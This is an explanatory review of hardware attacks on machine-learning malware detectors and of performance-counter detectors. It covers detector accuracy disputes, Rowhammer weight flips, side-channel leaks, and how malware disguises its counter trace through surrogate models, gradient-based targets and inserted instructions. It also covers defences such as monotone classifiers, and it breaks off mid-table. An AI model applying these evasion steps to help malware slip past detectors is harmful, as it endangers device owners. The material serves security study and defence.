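# Hardware attacks on machine-learning systems and what they mean for malware detection on devices

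## How malware is detected on a device, and where hardware comes in

Malware is software that steals data, damages systems or takes control of a device against its owner's wishes. Security products look for it on endpoints, the devices that people and organisations use directly, such as laptops, phones and embedded controllers. Traditionally, these products search for signatures, short byte sequences that analysts have picked out of known malware. A signature fails as soon as the malware's author changes those bytes, so most modern products add machine learning. A vendor trains a classifier to distinguish known malicious programs from known harmless ones, then ships it to customers to classify unlabelled programs.

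The classifier is itself a program running on a chip. Its parameters are stored in memory cells, its arithmetic takes time and draws power, and in some designs it takes the processor's event counts as input. An attacker can try to exploit any of these without changing the file that the detector examines. Most of the demonstrations surveyed in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2021) were attacks on image classifiers, and it is not obvious how much of that work applies to malware detection on ordinary devices.

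### What a detector takes in and puts out

A malware classifier takes in a list of numbers, called features, that describe one program. It outputs a score that estimates how likely the program is to be malware. The features can come from the file, from the program's behaviour in the operating system, or from the processor.

File features are the easiest to collect, because the device can compute them before the program runs. For Windows programs, *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) lists header fields, imported functions, text strings and counts of byte values among the usual ones. A malware author can change all of these without changing what the program does, by compressing or encrypting the file. Some products get around this by emulating the file, which means simulating its execution in software. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes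 a case from February 2018 in which a model on customers' machines classified an emulated file as malicious. The model applied a large set of decision trees to features computed from the sequence of processor instructions that the file went through.

Behavioural features record what a program does to the system, such as creating files, editing settings and starting other programs. They are harder to disguise, since ransomware, for example, has to encrypt files to work. But collecting them requires running the program.

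Detectors can also use signals from the processor, a level lower. Processors contain hardware performance counters, registers that count events such as cache misses (the data was not in fast memory) and mispredicted branches (the processor predicted the wrong next instruction). Different programs produce these events in different proportions, and a classifier can learn the proportions typical of malware. Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Blindness*, call such a classifier a hardware malware detector; here it is called a counter-based detector. Liu and colleagues give the two usual reasons for using one, low overhead and better resistance to tampering than software. Intel sells a technology of this kind for PCs. Detectors on small embedded devices can also use power consumption or electromagnetic emission, as *Feature-Oriented IoT Malware Analysis* (2025)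 describes.

Commercial products combine several of these sources and do some of the work off the device. According to Microsoft's documentation for Defender Antivirus, lightweight models on the client return a verdict within milliseconds, and a separate engine monitors processes after they start. When the client encounters an unknown threat, it sends a description or the file itself to larger models in the cloud. A hardware fault in one laptop can affect only the parts of this system that run on that laptop.

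### Counting the errors

A detector can miss malware or flag something harmless, and one figure cannot describe both errors. Saul and colleagues gave a general-purpose language model, Google's Gemini 3, reports on the behaviour of 500 malicious and 500 harmless programs and asked it to sort them. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Flagged as malware | Passed as benign | No answer |
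|---|---|---|---|
| 500 malicious programs | 481 | 16 | 3 |
| 500 harmless programs | 44 | 456 | 0 |

Recall is the share of malware that the detector flags, here 481 of 500, or 96.2%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless programs that it wrongly flags, here 44 of 500, or 8.8%. Saul and colleagues judged this false-positive rate too high for practical use. If a company's machines encountered 10,000 new programs, ten of them malicious, the detector would catch nine or ten of the malicious ones and raise about 880 false alarms, so only about one alarm in ninety would be genuine.

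The product flags every program that scores at or above a decision threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both the false-positive rate and recall, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at which it was measured. *False Alarm Test* (2026), by the antivirus testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, calls a high malware-detection score "effortless" for a product that accepts false positives. Vendors have often accepted lower recall to avoid false positives. In *Beyond the Hype*, Bridges, Oesch and colleagues (2020) tested four commercial tools on 3,536 files. The tools' alarms were nearly always right, but 37% of the malware went undetected.

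### Why a live endpoint is harder than a sandbox

Malware detectors now perform very well in laboratory tests. The full system in *Trident*, which combines file features, behavioural rules and a language model, reached 96.4% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.03% on Windows programs from 2019 and 2020. As in most research, its behavioural evidence came from sandboxes, which are isolated test machines where analysts run a program and record what it does. On a user's device, there is no time for a sandbox run before the program opens, so a detector has to rely on what happens on that device.

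In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues measured how much this reduces detection. They used about a million behaviour traces that an antivirus vendor had recorded on customers' Windows machines in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. The traces came from some 900 malicious and 25,000 harmless programs, none of which the vendor's earlier checks had been able to classify. In *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues had already used this collection to show that the same program behaves differently from one run to the next. Kaya and colleagues added sandbox traces of about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 harmless programs from the same period. They trained three kinds of neural network on programs that first appeared before April 2018, tested them on later ones, and compared recall at a false-positive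 rate of 1%.

Neural networks trained on sandbox traces caught about 95% of malware in a sandbox, but the best of them caught only about 17% on endpoint traces. Training on endpoint traces instead raised endpoint recall to about 49%. The fixes the team tried raised endpoint recall only to 22% with sandbox training and 52% with endpoint training.

Part of the drop occurs because signatures and file models handle the easy programs first, leaving harder ones for the behavioural detector. When Kaya and colleagues gave the sandbox test the same mix of malware families as the endpoint data, recall fell from 93% to 63% with no change of environment. The harmless programs that reach the detector are also hard to classify. Updates to Microsoft's own antivirus made up almost 8% of them, and the model gave these updates about two and a half times the average score for a harmless program because they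 alter sensitive parts of the system.

The rest comes from differences between the machines. Runs of related programs look much alike inside one sandbox but not on customers' computers, so a network trained in a sandbox learns quirks of that sandbox. For example, one file name appeared in 9% of the programs from one test system, always with malware, but on endpoints it was rare and never appeared with malware. Some malware also stops early if it detects a sandbox, which taught the networks that a very short trace is suspicious, although on endpoints it isn't. Sandboxes have improved since 2018, but in *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes*, Sui, Noureddine and colleagues (2026) could still tell seven current ones from real computers by the software they lacked.

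The exact percentages should be treated with some caution. The endpoint data are old, come from one vendor's customers and include only about 400 malicious programs for testing. The team also used the test data to help pick its best models, which would, if anything, inflate their results. More training data would help somewhat, since recall rose from 35% to 41% to 46% as the team used a quarter, half and all of its endpoint set. The 49% recall also applies only to the last stage of a product. If earlier checks stop 95% of malware and the last stage catches half of the remainder, the whole product catches about 97.5%. Still, these reservations are far too small to explain the gap between 95% and 17%. The gap matters for hardware attacks because experimenters usually report how far an attack lowers recall from its laboratory level, and a detector in the field may never have reached that level.

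### One program's way through a detector

A made-up counter-based detector, small enough to work out by hand, shows where hardware enters. A user opens an e-mail attachment. The file checks reach no verdict, so the program starts, and the processor counts events while it runs. The detector reads two counters and converts the raw counts into rates, so that long and short runs are comparable: 12 cache misses and 3 mispredicted branches per thousand instructions. Those are the features. The model multiplies each by a weight that it learned in training and adds a learned constant:

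z = 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 3 − 5 = 1.6

A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the result, z, into a score between 0 and 1, here 0.83. Because this is above the threshold of 0.7, the detector flags the program, and the security product quarantines it, alerts someone, or passes it to a slower, more thorough check. Real detectors usually have more features, and many use decision trees, which compare features with stored cut-offs without any multiplication, but the stages are the same.

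Hardware can interfere with this process at four points.

The first target is the signal the detector measures. Suppose the malware's author rewrites the program so that it causes 8 cache misses per thousand instructions instead of 12. Then z is 0, the score is 0.5 and the malware goes undetected, though every part of the detector works as designed.

An attacker can also damage the stored model or its logic. In the usual 32-bit format for fractions, 0.4 and 0.2 differ by a single bit. If that bit flips in the first weight, the original program scores 0.31 and passes, and the error affects every program the device runs until something restores the weight. If the decision logic is a circuit rather than a table of numbers, the equivalent fault is a comparator that always gives the same answer. The best-known way to cause such faults is Rowhammer, in which repeatedly accessing one row of memory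 cells flips bits in nearby rows.

Hardware can also leak information about a model. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) reviews attacks that recovered a neural network's structure, weights or inputs from its timing, its use of shared caches, its power draw or its electromagnetic emission. These leaks don't change a detector's verdicts, but they can help an attacker evade it. An attacker who has learned the toy detector's two weights, constant and threshold can calculate that a program with 3 mispredicted branches will pass if it has fewer than about ten cache misses per thousand instructions. The attacker then doesn't need to test variants on the victim's machine and risk an alarm.

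The chip that does the arithmetic can also affect the result. Two chips can round the same sum slightly differently, but this matters only when a program's score is very close to the threshold. A chip tampered with before sale could cause much more serious errors, for example by returning a low score whenever the input contains a particular pattern.

### Why this is not the usual adversarial example

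Most research on fooling malware classifiers concerns adversarial examples, inputs with small deliberate changes that lead a model to the wrong answer. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2021) describes the typical method, which is to insert or alter a few bytes that have no effect on how the malware runs, looking for a combination that the classifier accepts. An ordinary adversarial example changes only the input file, while the model's weights stay intact and the chip computes correctly. Liu and colleagues contrast this with hardware attacks, which can alter the parameters or the computation and leave the input unchanged.

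The two also spread differently. An altered file may evade detection on every device that runs the same model, without its author needing prior access to any of them. A flipped weight affects only one device, but it can help every later piece of malware on that device. Attacks on the processor signal fall somewhere in between. As with an adversarial example, the author changes the program, but the change has to alter what the program does to the processor while it runs, which adding a few idle bytes to the file won't do.

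### What the attacker must already control

How far a hardware attack matters in practice depends heavily on the access it needs, and four levels are enough to sort the attacks.

The lowest level of access is that of an ordinary program. In Sui and colleagues' definition for Windows, the malware runs as a normal user's process and can call the functions open to any such process, but it has no administrator rights and cannot access the kernel (the core of the operating system) or install further software. Much malware starts at this level, so attacks that work from it deserve the most attention.

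The next level is administrator or kernel control. These can count as one level because Microsoft does not treat the line between them as a security boundary. Landau, in an article for the security company Elastic, quotes Microsoft's explanation that administrators "are considered part of the Trusted Computing Base", the portion of the system that everything else has to trust. An attacker with this much control can often switch the detector off, so a hardware attack that requires it is worthwhile only if it achieves something more, such as a detector that still appears healthy.

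An attacker who has physical possession of a device can attach probes, disturb the power supply or open the chip's packaging. Mohammadi and colleagues give smart cameras and networked sensors as examples of devices open to such attacks. A laptop is a less convenient target because the attacker would have to take it and, for most purposes, return it.

An attacker with influence over the supply chain acts before the device reaches its owner. The attacker in *HAMLOCK* (2025) works inside a chip foundry or design house, can add circuits to the design, and has full access to the model's weights. That is a lot of access, and *HAMLOCK* acknowledges that such incidents have not been widely observed in deep-learning chips.

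## Detectors that read the processor's performance counters

Chip makers put performance counters into processors so that programmers could find out why their code ran slowly. Reading them adds little overhead, so security researchers began using them too, first to check whether someone had altered a known program and later to look for malware in general. Since 2018 researchers have disagreed about whether the counters are good enough to detect malware in general. If they aren't, an attacker gains little by using a hardware attack to corrupt their readings.

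### From events to a verdict

The designer of a counter-based detector first has to choose which events to count, because a processor can count only a few at once. *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware* (Zhou, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) lists 130 countable events on one generation of AMD processors and 196 on one generation of Intel's, but the AMD chips can count only six at a time and the Intel chips four. Software can switch between groups of events as a program runs, but it then has to estimate the counts it missed. Researchers in a laboratory can instead run the program several times and count different events each time, but on a user's machine the malware may have done its damage by the end of the first run.

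A detector that reads only a few counters can still be fairly accurate. In *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2024), Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues recorded 16 events on a Linux machine and trained 18 kinds of classifier on 3,700 malicious and 3,700 harmless samples. The best was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It classified 98.3% of the test samples correctly with all 16 events, 95.6% with four and 89.2% with two. The paper does not state whether the test programs also appeared in the training data, so these percentages are more useful for comparing numbers of counters than for predicting accuracy in real use.

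The choice of events also ties a detector to a processor. *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security* (Das, Werner and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes events that mean the same thing on every chip in a family, such as completed instructions, from events that depend on the chip's design, such as cache accesses. Many detectors rely on design-dependent events, so a model trained on one processor may need retraining for the next.

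Each counter holds a running total, which the detector then samples at intervals. Zhou and colleagues sampled theirs every millisecond for one minute. In *On the Feasibility of Online Malware Detection with Performance Counters* (2013), Demme, Maycock and colleagues sampled theirs every 25,000 or 50,000 clock cycles, which on a PC means tens of thousands of times a second. This slowed programs by about 5%. A processor core switches constantly between programs, and its counters record events from all of them, so the detector has to save and restore the totals at every switch. Das and colleagues observed 11,735 switches while running a single malware sample for one minute.

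The readings form a time series, which is usually too long and noisy to give to a classifier directly. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, each counter produced about 60,000 readings per run. The team divided each one-minute run into 32 intervals of just under two seconds and added up each counter's events within them. With six counters, this gave 192 totals per run. Principal component analysis then reduced these to 12 weighted sums that kept most of the variation, and these were the features.

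From there the detector works like the toy example in the previous section, but the designer still has to decide how much of the run to classify at once. Demme and colleagues tried classifying single readings, then the stretches between program switches, and got too many false positives both ways, so they combined the scores for a whole thread (one strand of a program's execution) or a whole application. Observing a program for longer makes the results more consistent, but it also gives malware more time to act.

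### What leaves a trace in the counters

Ransomware has to read, encrypt and write back each file, usually for thousands of files. Encryption applies the same short series of operations to each block of data, so the processor does a lot of arithmetic, with steady memory accesses and few unexpected branches. Cryptocurrency mining, in which malware uses the victim's processor to earn digital coins, is even more regular because it repeats one calculation for hours. Renaming the malware's functions or compressing its file does not remove the need to run these calculations.

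Demme and colleagues based their method on the idea that a program passes through phases, each with its own pattern of events, and that variants of the same malware have to carry out much the same subtasks. They give the example of a program that secretly logs a phone's location. It must start the GPS receiver, wait for a signal, decode the data, store the result and eventually send it somewhere, however its author rearranges the code.

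Many malicious acts have no such heavy or distinctive phase. A program that steals saved passwords reads a small file and sends a few kilobytes over the network, much as a mail program does. This may take a fraction of a second. The theft is malicious because the user did not agree to it, but the lack of consent does not change the cache activity that the counters measure.

Zhou and colleagues point out that ransomware and legitimate encryption tools perform the same operations and differ in who holds the key. Performance counters don't record this difference, so a counter-based detector can at best show that a program is encrypting heavily. Another method has to establish whether the encryption is legitimate.

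The clearest traces come from malware that attacks the processor itself. Demme and colleagues tested their classifiers on a cache attack, in which one program infers another's secrets by repeatedly filling the processor's fast memory and checking which of its own data the other program has displaced. The classifiers caught every attack without a false positive, although the training data included only 12 attack threads, all using variants of one technique. Botacin and Grégio reviewed the wider debate in *Why we need a theory of maliciousness*. They found counters particularly good at detecting malware that exploits side effects of the processor's design, but worse than traditional methods at detecting malware that works purely in software, which includes password stealers and most spyware.

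### The first malware results

Demme and colleagues were the first to use performance counters to recognise malware by its behaviour. They collected 503 malicious and 210 harmless programs and ran them on an Android development board and an Intel machine running Linux. For Android malware families with several variants, they trained on a third of the variants and tested on the rest. Their best-known result is an accuracy of nearly 90% at a false-positive rate of 3% for "some mobile malware".

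At a false-positive rate of up to 10%, the classifier flagged 93% of the threads from malicious Android apps. But 83% of those threads came from one family, AnserverBot, which the classifier was unusually good at detecting. It flagged 77% of the threads from the other 36 families combined, and from a quarter to all of the threads in individual families. Most of the harmless threads also came from one source, an Android networking service that the classifiers recognised easily, and the results were worse without it.

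Some of the misses may have been correct classifications. Malicious apps often contain a legitimate app with something added, and the team labelled every thread in such an app as malicious because it had no practical way to separate the legitimate threads from the malicious ones. If a classifier correctly passed the legitimate threads, they would still have counted as misses.

Rootkits, which hide an attacker's presence on a system, proved harder to detect. The kind Demme and colleagues tested has no program of its own to observe. It intercepts other programs and alters their execution only slightly, so the counts barely change. The researchers presented the work as a feasibility study and suggested, among other uses, that such a detector could serve as a first filter, picking out suspicious programs for slower, more thorough analysis.

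### The dispute over accuracy

Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale. They ran 962 malicious and 962 harmless programs 32 times each on AMD machines with Windows 7. They avoided virtual machines, which many earlier studies had used, because they found that the same program produced different counts inside one.

They mainly objected that earlier researchers had tested classifiers on new runs of programs already used in training, whereas a real detector has to recognise programs it was not trained on. They therefore tested both ways and reported the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are real). The first two columns of figures below come from a single division of the data into training and test sets. The last two are averages over 1,000 rounds, each of which tested every program or run once.

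| Classifier | Familiar programs, one split | New programs, one split | Familiar programs, average | New programs, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.8% | 81.3% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| Decision tree | 83.4% | 80.2% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.6% | 80.2% | 82.3% | 82.2% |
| AdaBoost | 75.0% | 70.3% | 72.3% | 73.4% |
| Neural network | 78.8% | 35.7% | 74.0% | 73.7% |
| Naive Bayes | 14.3% | 9.9% | 12.2% | 12.2% |

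In the single split, every classifier did worse on new programs, and the neural network's performance collapsed. In the averages, the difference almost disappears. New programs made the results more variable, but the collapse was mostly due to an unlucky split. The paper's data therefore give little support to the claim that testing on familiar programs had inflated earlier results. The average difference is likely small partly because the malware came from only 35 families, so a "new" program usually had close relatives in the training set. Entirely new families would probably be harder to detect.

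The criticism also applies only partly to Demme and colleagues. For 19 of their 37 Android malware families, they had only one variant and tested on the same program they had trained on. But those families accounted for less than 2% of the malware threads, and none of the harmless test apps had been used in training.

The more serious problem is that the scores are low under either method. On new programs in the single split, the random forest had a precision of 84.4% and a recall of 78.4%. With equal numbers of malicious and harmless runs, that implies a false-positive rate of about 14.5%. Zhou and colleagues warned that a detector like those in earlier studies would flag 264 of the 1,323 program files in a standard Windows 7 installation. They got this number by multiplying the number of files by the share of alarms that are false, rather than by the share of harmless files that set off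 an alarm. If those files behave like the test programs, the random forest's false-positive rate gives about 190 false alarms, which is still too many for a usable product.

A different design might have scored somewhat higher. Zhou and colleagues chose their six events by running seven ordinary office programs and keeping the events that principal component analysis could summarise with the least error. This method favours events that are easy to compress, whether or not they help distinguish malware. But four of the six matched events used in earlier studies, so the method may have lowered the score only slightly. The team also excluded malware that ran for less than a minute and ran the rest offline, while harmless programs were online and received random clicks and keystrokes. The team argued that the network difference did not affect the counts. If it did, it probably made the two groups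 easier to tell apart.

They then hid ransomware inside Notepad++, a common text editor. The modified editor encrypted one picture every five seconds. Five of the six classifiers never correctly flagged it. The sixth, AdaBoost, reached a precision of 50.9%, about what random guessing between the modified and original editors would give. The editor's normal activity had masked the encryption in the counter readings. At one file every five seconds, however, encrypting 10,000 files would take almost 14 hours, during which other parts of a security product could detect the attack. The experiment is an early example of malware that avoids detection by changing its hardware trace, the subject of the next section.

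Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2021) reported the same experiment and numbers again in *A Cautionary Tale about Detecting Malware Using Hardware Performance Counters*. They added that later researchers had adopted better methods, including tests outside virtual machines, more thorough validation and tools that keep other programs' events out of the readings. Like Botacin and Grégio, they also accepted that counters could help detect low-level attacks on hardware.

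### Whether the counts themselves are right

Das and colleagues objected that two identical runs of a program can produce different counts, because interrupts, memory layout and other activity on the machine affect them. This problem arises before any classifier is applied. They reviewed 41 security papers that used performance counters. All 41 recommended them, but only four acknowledged this variation and none corrected for it. In other fields, such as performance analysis and high-performance computing, more than 45% of the papers reviewed advised against relying on counters.

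The team also ran small test programs whose correct counts it could work out by hand. In one, a single repeating instruction wrote to memory a million times, and the counter recorded 253 instructions. The processor had counted the repeating instruction once. Nearly all the other counts came from page faults, interruptions in which the operating system supplies memory that is not yet in place, each of which added one. A malicious program could therefore raise its own count by causing page faults on purpose.

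Das and colleagues tested how much sloppy measurement harms malware detection by recording 313 malware samples and five common applications in two ways. One method saved and restored the counters at every program switch, and the other, common in earlier research, did not. The more careful method raised the average F1 score from 87% to 89% when the task was to separate malware from harmless programs, and from about 75% to 82% when a decision tree had to sort readings into 14 malware families and Internet Explorer. The error rate was still far too high for a product, even though the tests used virtual machines and a very narrow set of harmless software. Das and colleagues concluded that counters are "too fragile to be used as the sole source of features".

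### The case that the method works

*Hardware-based Malware Detectors Actually Work* (2022), by Konstantinou and colleagues at the Saudi research university KAUST, is the most direct reply. It traces the method from academic research to industry, with three kinds of example: the protection of power-grid equipment under RADICS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA; research from 2015 that used counters to detect modified firmware, the built-in software of an embedded device; and Intel's commercial technology for PCs.

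After years of laboratory studies, this is some evidence that organisations found counters useful enough to deploy. But adoption doesn't measure how much malware a detector misses or how many false alarms it raises, so it cannot refute the measurements of Zhou and colleagues.

The first two examples also involve an easier task. A controller in a power station runs the same few programs every day. A detector can learn the normal counts for those programs and report any departure, without needing examples of malware. This approach is called anomaly detection. On a laptop, the user may open a game, a video editor and a new browser in one afternoon, so almost any pattern of counts could be normal. In a doctoral thesis on hardware-based detection, Chenet found that unpredictable applications hinder even anomaly detectors, and recommended tailoring classifiers to the application they protect.

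Specifying the task resolves much of the dispute over performance counters. They are promising on devices with a fixed job, against attacks on the processor, and against malware that has to compute heavily. But they have performed badly in the more careful experiments as a general test of whether an unknown program on a PC is malicious.

### What runs on PCs in 2026

Intel's Threat Detection Technology is the main commercial use of the idea on endpoints. It applies machine learning to performance-counter readings, and Microsoft's security product for organisations, Defender for Endpoint, uses the results, as KAUST describes. CrowdStrike's Falcon, another widely used security product, uses Intel's technology too. The technology also includes memory scanning with the help of the graphics processor, so a product that uses it does not necessarily read counters for every kind of threat.

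Intel says the technology detects 93% of top ransomware variants, but it doesn't give a false-positive rate with that figure. Ransomware is among the malware most likely to leave a clear trace in the counters, and the figure doesn't apply to password stealers, spyware or malware in general.

DTECT, announced in March 2026, applies an AI model to x86 machine code, the instructions that Intel and AMD processors execute, instead of to performance counts. Unlike these instructions, counts of cache misses depend partly on the rest of the machine, as Das and colleagues found, and reflect the program only indirectly. However, a model that reads the instructions has to handle the many ways to write the same program.

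### Why an alarm from the counters is not enough

Malware is rare, so false alarms can swamp real ones here just as they did for the language model in the previous section. Most of the studies above used roughly equal numbers of malicious and harmless samples, which is convenient for training but nothing like a real device. Suppose a counter-based detector has a recall of 97% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which is far better than anything Zhou and colleagues measured. Suppose also that one program in 10,000 is malicious. Among a million programs, the outcome would be:

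| | Programs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 97 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,096 |

Only 97 of the 10,096 alarms are real, or about one in 104. In general, if r is the recall, f the false-positive rate and p the share of programs that are malicious, then the share of alarms that are real is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

Because p is so small, the result depends mostly on the false-positive rate, f. Raising recall from 97% to 100% would add three real alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

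The calculation also assumes one verdict per program, but a detector that monitors running programs must check them repeatedly. If it gives a verdict every minute, a program left open for an eight-hour working day receives 480 verdicts, any of which could be a false alarm.

A vendor can deal with this by using the counter signal to trigger a second check. Suppose that check clears 99% of the false alarms and confirms 95% of the real ones. Of the 10,096 alarms, about 92 real and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half are now real, but five more malicious programs are missed. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. A backup program that encrypts a whole disk could set off both a counter-based detector and a monitor that watches for rapid changes to files. The program's publisher, or the number of other customers who run it, would be better evidence for clearing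 it.

This is close to the first-stage filter that Demme and colleagues proposed in 2013. Chenet also considers hardware-based detection promising, "especially if combined with software detection". When the two are combined, an attacker who evades the counter-based detector still faces the file checks and behavioural monitoring.

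## Malware that changes its own hardware trace

The ransomware that Zhou and colleagues hid inside a text editor escaped detection because the editor's normal activity happened to mask it. An attacker can also create such a disguise deliberately, by adding harmless operations to the malware's usual ones so that the processor's event counts move towards those of a legitimate program.

The attack has three steps. The attacker first trains a surrogate model to reproduce the detector's verdicts. Next, the attacker uses the surrogate to compute which change in the readings would alter the verdict. Finally, the attacker runs extra operations alongside the malware to produce that change. The attacker can do the first two steps on their own computer, and the third usually needs only the access of an ordinary program. In all the experiments below, the researchers built or rebuilt the detectors themselves,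 so the results concern this kind of detector rather than any commercial product.

### Copying the detector

To train a surrogate, the attacker needs the detector's classifications. *RHMD* (Khasawneh, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the attacker has a machine with a similar detector and can run any program on it. This is realistic for a product that anyone can buy, but less so for a monitor that a factory builds for its own equipment. The team collected 3,000 malicious and 554 harmless Windows programs and trained the victim detectors on 60% of them. The attacker got another 20% to train the surrogate and the last 20% to test it. The surrogate learns from the victim's classifications, including the wrong ones, because the attacker wants to predict the detector's output rather than to detect malware.

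The attacker can also find out how the detector works by trial and error. The victim detector classified stretches of 10,000 instructions, and surrogates trained on stretches of other lengths agreed with it less often. The researchers used the same method to identify which of three kinds of feature the victim used: the mix of instruction types, the pattern of memory addresses, or events such as taken branches. This works only if the attacker's guesses include the right feature. With the right settings, a neural-network surrogate disagreed with a logistic-regression victim in less than 1% of cases. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum, like the toy detector in the first section. Agreement was somewhat lower when the victim was also a neural network.

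The attacker's 20% share was only about 700 programs, but each program can supply many examples, because a run of 15 million instructions contains 1,500 stretches of 10,000. A product that reports only whether it raised an alarm would reveal much less. An attacker who can't query the detector may sometimes be able to reconstruct it from physical leakage, such as its power draw.

### Computing the change

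The attacker knows the surrogate's parameters and can therefore calculate how its verdict responds to each reading. Pudukotai Dinakarrao, Amberkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attack on Microarchitectural Events based Malware Detectors*, did this with the fast gradient sign method, a formula from research on image classifiers:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the list of counter readings from the malware, y is the true label ("malware"), and θ stands for the surrogate's parameters. The loss, L, grows as the surrogate's answer moves away from the true label. The gradient, ∇ₓL, gives, for each reading, the rate at which the loss grows as that reading rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 for up and −1 for down. The formula therefore moves every reading by the same step size, ε, in whichever direction makes the surrogate more wrong, and x′ is the resulting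 list of target readings.

A small example shows why the result may need adjusting. Suppose a detector computes

score = 2a − b − 0.5

and flags a program if the score is positive. Here a is the program's total number of cache misses and b its total number of branch instructions, both divided by fixed constants to keep the numbers small. A piece of malware with a = 0.8 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6, so the detector flags it. For this program, the loss grows when a falls or b rises. With ε = 0.3, the formula gives a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, for a score of −0.3.

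But the malware may need all its cache misses to work, and extra work can't remove them. In that case, the attacker can only raise b by adding branches. Raising b to 1.2 gives 1.6 − 1.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the malware passes. But the extra branches must not cause many cache misses. If they raise a from 0.8 to 0.9, the score goes back up to 0.1 and the detector flags the program again.

### Adding the work

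Pudukotai Dinakarrao and colleagues used about 12,000 benign and 12,000 malicious programs to build their surrogate. They tried four kinds of model and chose a neural network with 16 inputs. They then wrote a harmless program that causes cache misses and branch events, and measured how the counts depended on its settings. They could then produce target counts with an average error of about 2%. Where a target was below the program's own count, they inserted delays to spread its events over a longer time.

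The extra work cut the detector's accuracy from a modest 82.76% to 18.04%. The team used the surrogate as the victim in this test, which makes the attack easier than it would be against an unknown model. In a separate test on a logistic-regression detector, accuracy fell to 5.1%, so the attack also worked on another kind of model.

The drop in accuracy also overstates how well the malware hid. The attack was meant to undermine trust in the detector, so it made harmless programs look malicious as well. On a test set with equal numbers of harmless and malicious programs, hiding all the malware would have lowered accuracy only to about 41%. Recall, which fell from 83% to 18%, is a better measure of evasion. A recall of 18% and a precision of 45% would give an F1 score of about 26%, but the paper reports 10%, possibly because it averaged its figures over the two classes.

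The attack also had few counts to control. The network had 16 inputs, but the paper shows the team manipulating only cache misses, branch instructions and mispredicted branches. Kuruvila, Kundu and Basu (2020) point out in *Defending Hardware-based Malware Detectors against Adversarial Attacks* that a detector limited to a few counters is easier to attack if the attacker knows which ones it uses.

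Kuruvila and colleagues repeated the attack with four counters and 300 programs of each kind. Their two detectors started at about 76% accuracy. When they tested 50 disguised malicious programs alongside 50 unmodified harmless ones, precision fell from 76% to 54% for a decision tree and from 72% to 51% for a neural network. These drops aren't comparable with the much larger one in the 2019 result, which was in accuracy rather than precision. If the false-positive rate stayed the same, these figures imply that recall fell from 76–78% to about 30%.

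In the 2019 attack, the extra work ran in a separate thread, so the malware's own code stayed intact. Pudukotai Dinakarrao and colleagues do not report testing whether the disguised malware still did its damage or how much it slowed down. The separate thread may also be a weakness, because a detector that scores each thread on its own, as some of Demme and colleagues' did, would still get nearly the same counts from the malicious thread.

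Khasawneh and colleagues had instead inserted extra instructions throughout the malware itself. They used the surrogate's weights to choose the instruction type that counted most strongly towards a benign verdict. Randomly chosen instructions did not help, so the attack needed the surrogate. Against logistic regression, inserting one chosen instruction before each branch hid most of the malware and made the programs about 10% larger and 10% slower. Against a neural network, two instructions per branch evaded detection 80% of the time. The added instructions did not affect the malware's data or results, so in principle it still worked.

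These tests used the mix of instruction types, which is the easiest feature to control because each added instruction raises the share of its own type. Khasawneh and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may not be able to control cache and branch events as directly. The 80% figure may therefore be too high for a detector that counts those events. They also proposed a defence that switches unpredictably between several detectors.

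### When extra work cannot help

Extra work can only add events to a program's total. It fooled the toy detector only because b had a negative weight, which made a large number of branches count as a sign of harmlessness. A score that never falls when any count rises is called monotone, and extra work cannot lower it. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) describes the same principle for security classifiers in general: if the features are monotone too, added content can only make malware look more malicious.

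Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, give a short proof that relies on two conditions. Let φ(P) be the features of a program P, and let f be the function that computes a score from them. The first condition is that the attacker can turn P into P′ only by changes that never lower a feature, so that φ(P) ≤ φ(P′). The second is that f is monotone, meaning that the score never falls when features rise. Then f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)), so a program that reached the detection threshold before the change still reaches it afterwards.

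Dividing the counts by the number of instructions breaks the first condition. The toy detector in the first section had positive weights for both its features, but these were rates: 12 cache misses and 3 mispredicted branches per thousand instructions. Suppose that for every thousand instructions the malware's author adds 500 simple calculations that cause neither event. The totals stay the same, but the rates fall to 8 and 2, so

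z = 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 − 5 = −0.6.

The score falls from 0.83 to 0.35, below the threshold of 0.7. The attacker lowered it by diluting the suspicious events with extra ones, even though the detector doesn't treat extra events as a sign that a program is safe.

Counting over short, fixed intervals has a similar effect, because malware that pauses or alternates with other work causes fewer events in each interval. Using totals for the whole run would avoid both problems, but a browser left open all day would then accumulate more cache misses than most malware.

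Gimenez and colleagues tested both conditions on features of Windows program files. They compared a standard set of several thousand features, some of which an attacker can lower, with 40 chosen because they are hard to lower. The models below all use decision trees. The AUC is the chance that a random malicious program scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. The last column gives the share of 200 malicious programs that none of eight automated attacks could disguise.

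| Features | Model | AUC | Resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
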